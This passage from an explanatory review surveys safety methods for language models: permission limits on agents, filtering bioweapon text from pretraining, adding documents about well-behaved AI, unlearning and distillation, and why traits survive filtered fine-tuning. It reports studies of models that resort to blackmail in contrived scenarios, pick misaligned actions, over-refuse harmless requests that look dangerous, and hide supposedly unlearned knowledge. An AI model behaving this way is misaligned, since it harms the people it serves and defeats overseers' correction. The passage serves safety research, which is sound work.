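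### Rules and their purposes

The main objection to relying on hard constraints is that no formal test fully captures honesty, tact or most kinds of harm. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in its source but not that it represents the author fairly. It can block a list of insulting words, but a model can still humiliate someone in polite language. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A list of approved recipients guarantees that an agent cannot email private data to anyone else, but no existing method offers a comparable guarantee about a model's judgement.

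An agent can also satisfy a rule without doing what the rule's author intended. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions because they came from an untrusted source. The agent never opened them, decided from the amount alone that a large payment looked suspicious, and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success and the agent broke no policy, but the agent had ignored the descriptions, which a careful person would have checked first.

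Supporters of hard constraints can reply that a developer often doesn't need a definition of harm. A company can stop an agent from deleting its backups by denying it permission, without deciding what counts as malice or carelessness. This reduces the number of deleted backups to zero, and the developer doesn't have to measure how often the agent would otherwise have deleted them. Hard constraints can also guarantee the format of a payment order or the validity of a proof. Preference training can't guarantee any behaviour, including where the email to John goes, but a rule about recipients won't make that email kind or accurate, so the two methods are poor substitutes for each other.

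The reply is weaker for agents with open-ended jobs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an administrator can list the permissions a conventional program needs because its tasks are fixed, but an agent's needs change with each request and sometimes halfway through one. Asking the user to approve exceptions lets the agent do some of the tasks the restrictions would block. However, tired or busy people approve things they shouldn't, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn, and an agent that needs supervision saves less work.

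Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for narrower purposes. A customer-service assistant, for example, could choose from a fixed set of actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order, and never read the results, so nothing in them could redirect it. They also considered this design for an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer. That assistant would be just as secure, but it would lose most of the advantage of using a language model, which is the ability to recognise things like an unlabelled tax document.

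## Changing or removing the behaviour at its source

Developers can also change what a model learns, instead of restricting its outputs or making some of them rarer. They can leave text out of the training data, add text, or train a finished model to forget something. These methods can come close to removing a body of facts, because the facts come from a small share of the documents. A tendency such as continuing a pattern is harder to remove because it comes from nearly all of them.

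### Leaving facts out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with and some without biology text that could help someone make a biological weapon. It measured the models' knowledge with a public test of related facts that are harmless in themselves.

The filter uses a list of terms that another language model compiled from documents on the subject. About 92% of pretraining documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept. A small classifier can then check the rest and reject only those that are really about the subject. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. For most of the training data, though, the researchers were stricter and dropped every document with two or more listed terms.

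Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On this test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer with the others hidden. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

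The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had left out. The models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas at most a few hundred steps had consistently undone earlier safeguards. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject.

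This is what the further-training test should show if the knowledge is absent, because a model cannot recover a fact it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used for retraining, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

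Filtering works less well when the information is in the context. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract with the question, because they had learned to read from the text that remained after filtering. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences did so once someone had also retrained the model.

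A company that runs its own model could benefit from this weakness by giving only trusted researchers access to a database on the subject. Anthropic has studied a related approach that confines such knowledge to separate modules that an operator can switch on or off.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, which worked no better than leaving biology out of the training data. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

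### Facts and tendencies

Filters have done less well against toxic text. In two other studies, models that had seen less harmful text in pretraining were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filters are better at keeping a model from learning specific facts than from picking up general tendencies. A particular fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model can't work it out from the rest. But being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from text that no filter would catch.

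The tendency to continue patterns is even harder to filter out of the training data. Suppose an article is about an engineer called Okonkwo. A model might give the name a probability of one in 100,000 at the first mention, for a loss of 11.5. Once it has learned that names recur, it might give a later mention a probability of one in two, for a loss of 0.69. Expecting patterns such as repeated names, rhyme schemes and table columns to continue lowers the loss on almost every document. A developer could delete every page that contains repeated mistakes, and the model would still learn to expect more of whatever came before. Preventing that would mean deleting all text in which earlier words help to predict later ones, which would leave nothing to learn a language from.

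The same goes for the preference for probable answers, since a model can't learn to predict text without learning which sequences are common. Filtering could even make guessing worse, because the model can't answer questions about the deleted facts and may invent answers unless its developer has taught it to abstain. An invented answer about a weapon is probably safer than a true one, but a filter that also removes ordinary medical text could leave patients with false advice.

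Some tendencies fall in between. As the blackmail tests suggested, developers have some hope of changing how a model expects an AI to behave.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues, whose models kept their gains through the harmless fine-tuning described earlier, compared two ways of changing behaviour at its source. They either filtered out most discussion of AI or kept it and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved well. They also trained a model with documents about AIs that behaved badly. The documents were news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories.

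Each scenario in the test had one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers had generated matching documents for 2,671 of the scenarios, on average about 2,800 of each kind per scenario, and none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
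| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence that it had learned to expect bad behaviour from AIs. The rise to 51% could mean only that it had lost a slight preference for behaving well. The fall to 9% is much harder to explain away, particularly as the result was even better on the scenarios without matching documents. However, those scenarios had the same format and author (Claude Opus 4.5) as the rest.

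Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Many of the added documents showed an AI considering a misaligned action and deciding against it. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about such choices, so the model relied mostly on how people behave in ordinary text.

After post-training, and when told to behave well, the model trained on good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about misaligned AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one, which counts against the idea that a model simply takes on the behaviour described in its training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more examples of bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for later training to target, as in the work on toxic pretraining data.

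Developers may be able to use this method without training a model from scratch. When the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training, the rate after post-training was 15.2%, against 13.2% when they spread them throughout. The method lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points. The models were too small for agentic tasks, though, and choosing between two written options is very different from running a company's email account. The extra documents also did not protect the models against the emergent misalignment that can follow narrow fine-tuning.

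### Teaching reasons

Kutasov and colleagues did test larger models in agentic scenarios. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour far more when the assistant explained its ethical reasons. A larger dataset of this kind, with about 85 million tokens, brought misbehaviour down to about 1%.

Only 3 million tokens of quite different data produced the same result. This data consisted of conversations in which a user has a reasonable goal, could reach it by breaking a rule or escaping oversight, and asks the assistant for advice. The assistant has no tools and faces no dilemma of its own, whereas in the tests it has to decide what to do itself. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on either the smaller or the larger test-like dataset. This suggests it learned something more general than how to recognise the test.

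To make the training data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, training only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 19%, so the subject of the conversations was not enough on its own.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models, before any chat training, on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that acted admirably. The stories described the characters' reasons and feelings as well as their actions, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The model learned less about the constitution when the documents were rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers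 think this is because models have already been trained to learn facts from documents, while chats mainly teach them how to use what they have learned.

The advantage lasted through the harmlessness-only reinforcement learning described earlier, though that training pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

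Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that training a model on documents about how it is meant to behave can determine what it learns from later examples. Two models given different documents and then identical fine-tuning could end up with different values. When training examples fit both a narrow rule and a broad one, a document explaining the reason for the examples could therefore make the model more likely to learn the broad one.

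A model can also generalise too far. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to agree or disagree with 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", while disturbing its internal states to make the training more robust. The training included no harmful requests, but the model's error rate on unfamiliar sets of harmful requests fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. The model also refused 97.3% of the harmless requests in a test where they were designed to look dangerous, so part of the gain may come from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

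### Making a model forget

Filtering has to happen before training, and a developer may discover too late that a model knows something it shouldn't. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge afterwards. The developer collects examples of what the model should lose (the forget set) and what it should keep (the retain set). One common method, gradient difference, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta) - L_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta),$$

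where each $L$ is the usual next-token loss. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the forget set while the other term preserves the rest. Other methods push the model's predictions on the forget set towards a uniform distribution, or push its internal states there in a random direction.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.2 3B about 200 invented authors, then tried four methods of making it forget two of them. On ordinary questions, the best result scored 0.999 out of 1, almost indistinguishable from a model that had never read about those two. But when the researchers varied how they asked, an automated judge found information the model was meant to have forgotten in 73–84% of the answers, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

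Those percentages are probably less exact than they look. The test had only 40 questions, and the judge counted an answer as a leak if it revealed even a fairly small part of the truth. A person who checked ten answers agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the model had made up something plausible but wrong, so a model that had never read about the authors might also have "leaked" occasionally. Translating the questions into seven other languages recovered very little, about 3%, though by a different measure. The results of the new-inputs test therefore depend a good deal on which inputs one tries.

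Anthropic tested 23 models that had supposedly unlearned facts about computer security, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘*, 2026). Some scored close to chance when they had to pick a lettered option. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the written answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known before unlearning. Some unlearning methods seemed to disrupt the model's processing whenever it read about the subject, while others let it work out the answer and then suppressed it in the last layers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) also found supposedly unlearned knowledge in models' internal states, and proposes training against a probe that looks for it there.

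### Why matching outputs is not enough

Perhaps these methods produced only poor imitations of a model that never had the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested a nearly perfect imitation. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's next-token probabilities on both languages until the two models' predictions hardly differed.

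When the researchers trained both models on Korean again, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same oracle, learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. The researchers got the same result with arithmetic when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

The oracle never had the ability, so it provides the comparison that the studies of relapse lacked. The comparison shows that two models can give almost the same outputs while one still holds most of what it needs to relearn a skill. RLHF also scores a model only on its outputs, so even a perfect score would not establish that a behaviour had gone from the weights. But the weakness isn't peculiar to RLHF, because the bilingual model had supervised targets for every token, which give far more detailed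 guidance than a reward.

Distillation may offer a remedy. It trains a new model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). If the teacher has unlearned Korean well enough that its outputs reveal almost none of it, a student that starts from random weights has no way to learn it. Lee, Foote and colleagues found that students of unlearned teachers resisted relearning much better than the teachers themselves, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data.

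Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and letting it recover by copying its undamaged self. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\mathrm{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ its scale. With $\alpha$ at 0 nothing changes, and with $\alpha$ at 1 only noise remains. A larger $\alpha$ makes the forgetting last longer but the recovery costlier. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing power. Someone had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to judge all of it.

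The results were weaker for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary pretrained model, when tested with questions about weapons. The method made unlearning more durable but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about 5%, and rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues think they trained the model on too little text for it to recover, equivalent to 0.015% of its original training data.

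Distillation can remove only what the teacher model doesn't express in its outputs. This works for a language or a body of facts that the teacher no longer uses, but not for the tendency to continue patterns, because the teacher does this in every paragraph it writes and the student will learn to do the same.

### Why traits survive filtered fine-tuning data

Developers often fine-tune a new model on an earlier model's answers, which can pass on unwanted traits. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of the safety-relevant traits in its Gemini models to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, not to reinforcement learning. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reported that deleting the fine-tuning examples that show a trait works poorly as a way to remove it.

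The researchers studied three traits: doubting that the year was 2026, blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario, and expressing distress when a user kept saying the model was wrong. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, varying only the source of the answers. The fine-tuned model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when the answers came from another Gemini model. Both traits largely disappeared when the researchers used the answers chosen by Olmo's developers, which came from two other models. The source of the answers had much less effect on the distress.

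They then focused on the 734 prompts for which one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on those prompts alone removed the doubts about the date, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that had led to role-play, perhaps because a model that readily takes on roles will also take on a villain's role.

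Deleting examples of a tendency from the training data is less effective than deleting a fact, because the remaining documents can teach the tendency but can't supply the fact. The student model still has to respond somehow when a date comes up, and everything else it has learned from Gemini favours that tendency. The remaining answers may contain mild versions of the trait that a filter misses, or they may teach the student a general assistant character that includes the trait. Google DeepMind could not determine which explanation was right. It did find evidence against a hidden signal that passes only between models with the same starting weights, because this teacher and student had different ones.

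The blackmail result should be read with some caution because Olmo itself hardly ever identified an opportunity for blackmail. A student could inherit this failure and appear better behaved than it is. However, the student trained on Olmo's answers was also the least likely to commit blackmail when it did identify an opportunity. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all cases where one of the models had refused a request, raised the rate of blackmail.

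Replacing answers works only if the developer has a teacher without the trait. Google DeepMind suggests that reinforcement learning could produce such a teacher, and later models could then learn the better behaviour from its answers.
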